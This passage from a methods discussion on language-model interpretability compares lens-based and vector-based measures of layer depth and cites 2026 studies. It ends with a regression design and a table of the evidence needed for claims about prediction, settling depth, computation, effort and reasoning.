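Measures based on vectors and on predictions can also disagree even when both work as intended. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the vectors for the same word in different contexts in three models. The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together near the end, but the predictions read from them differed most in the late layers. The choice of measure would therefore change which layers appear most important.

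Even two trained lenses can give different top tokens for the same hidden state. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the tuned lens with far fewer parameters. In GPT-2 small, its top token matched the standard tuned lens's 70% of the time on average, and 57% at the earliest layer. A settling depth based on the top token could therefore change with the choice of lens. The paper also reports training 482 of the smaller lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, so compute is less of a reason to use only one lens.

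### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much evidence a number needs depends on the claim. If the claim is that it predicts correct answers, researchers could fit a model such as

log-odds of a correct answer = q + b · depth + c · length + d · output entropy

where q is a separate constant for each question. The coefficient b then shows whether answers with a higher depth score are more often right than other answers to the same question with similar length and uncertainty. The test should use questions that played no part in choosing the thresholds. Even a clearly positive b would support only prediction, because a number can be useful for choosing answers without measuring effort.

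Testing a claim about where in a model something happens requires intervening on the model. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is easiest to read aren't always the parts where changing it works best. A limit on capacity, such as opaque serial depth, can't replace any of this evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A higher number **predicts a correct answer** | Results for single answers to new questions, with length and output entropy held fixed, and a comparison with choosing answers at random |
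| One **token** settles later than another in the same model | Tokens of the same type with similar output entropy, and the same order under a second lens |
| One **model** uses more of its depth than another | The same text for both models, a baseline for each (such as random weights or 2L/(L + 1)), and a check that the lens reads both equally well |
| A **computation** happens at a particular layer | Patching that changes the result at that layer and moves the output as expected, with other layers and unrelated changes as controls |
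| The model made more **effort** | A definition of effort other than compute per token, matched easy and hard problems that the model solves, and a measure that rises in a model known to use more layers for harder problems |
| The model was **reasoning** | Swaps of an intermediate result that change the later steps and the answer to match, with tests that rule out shortcuts and copying |
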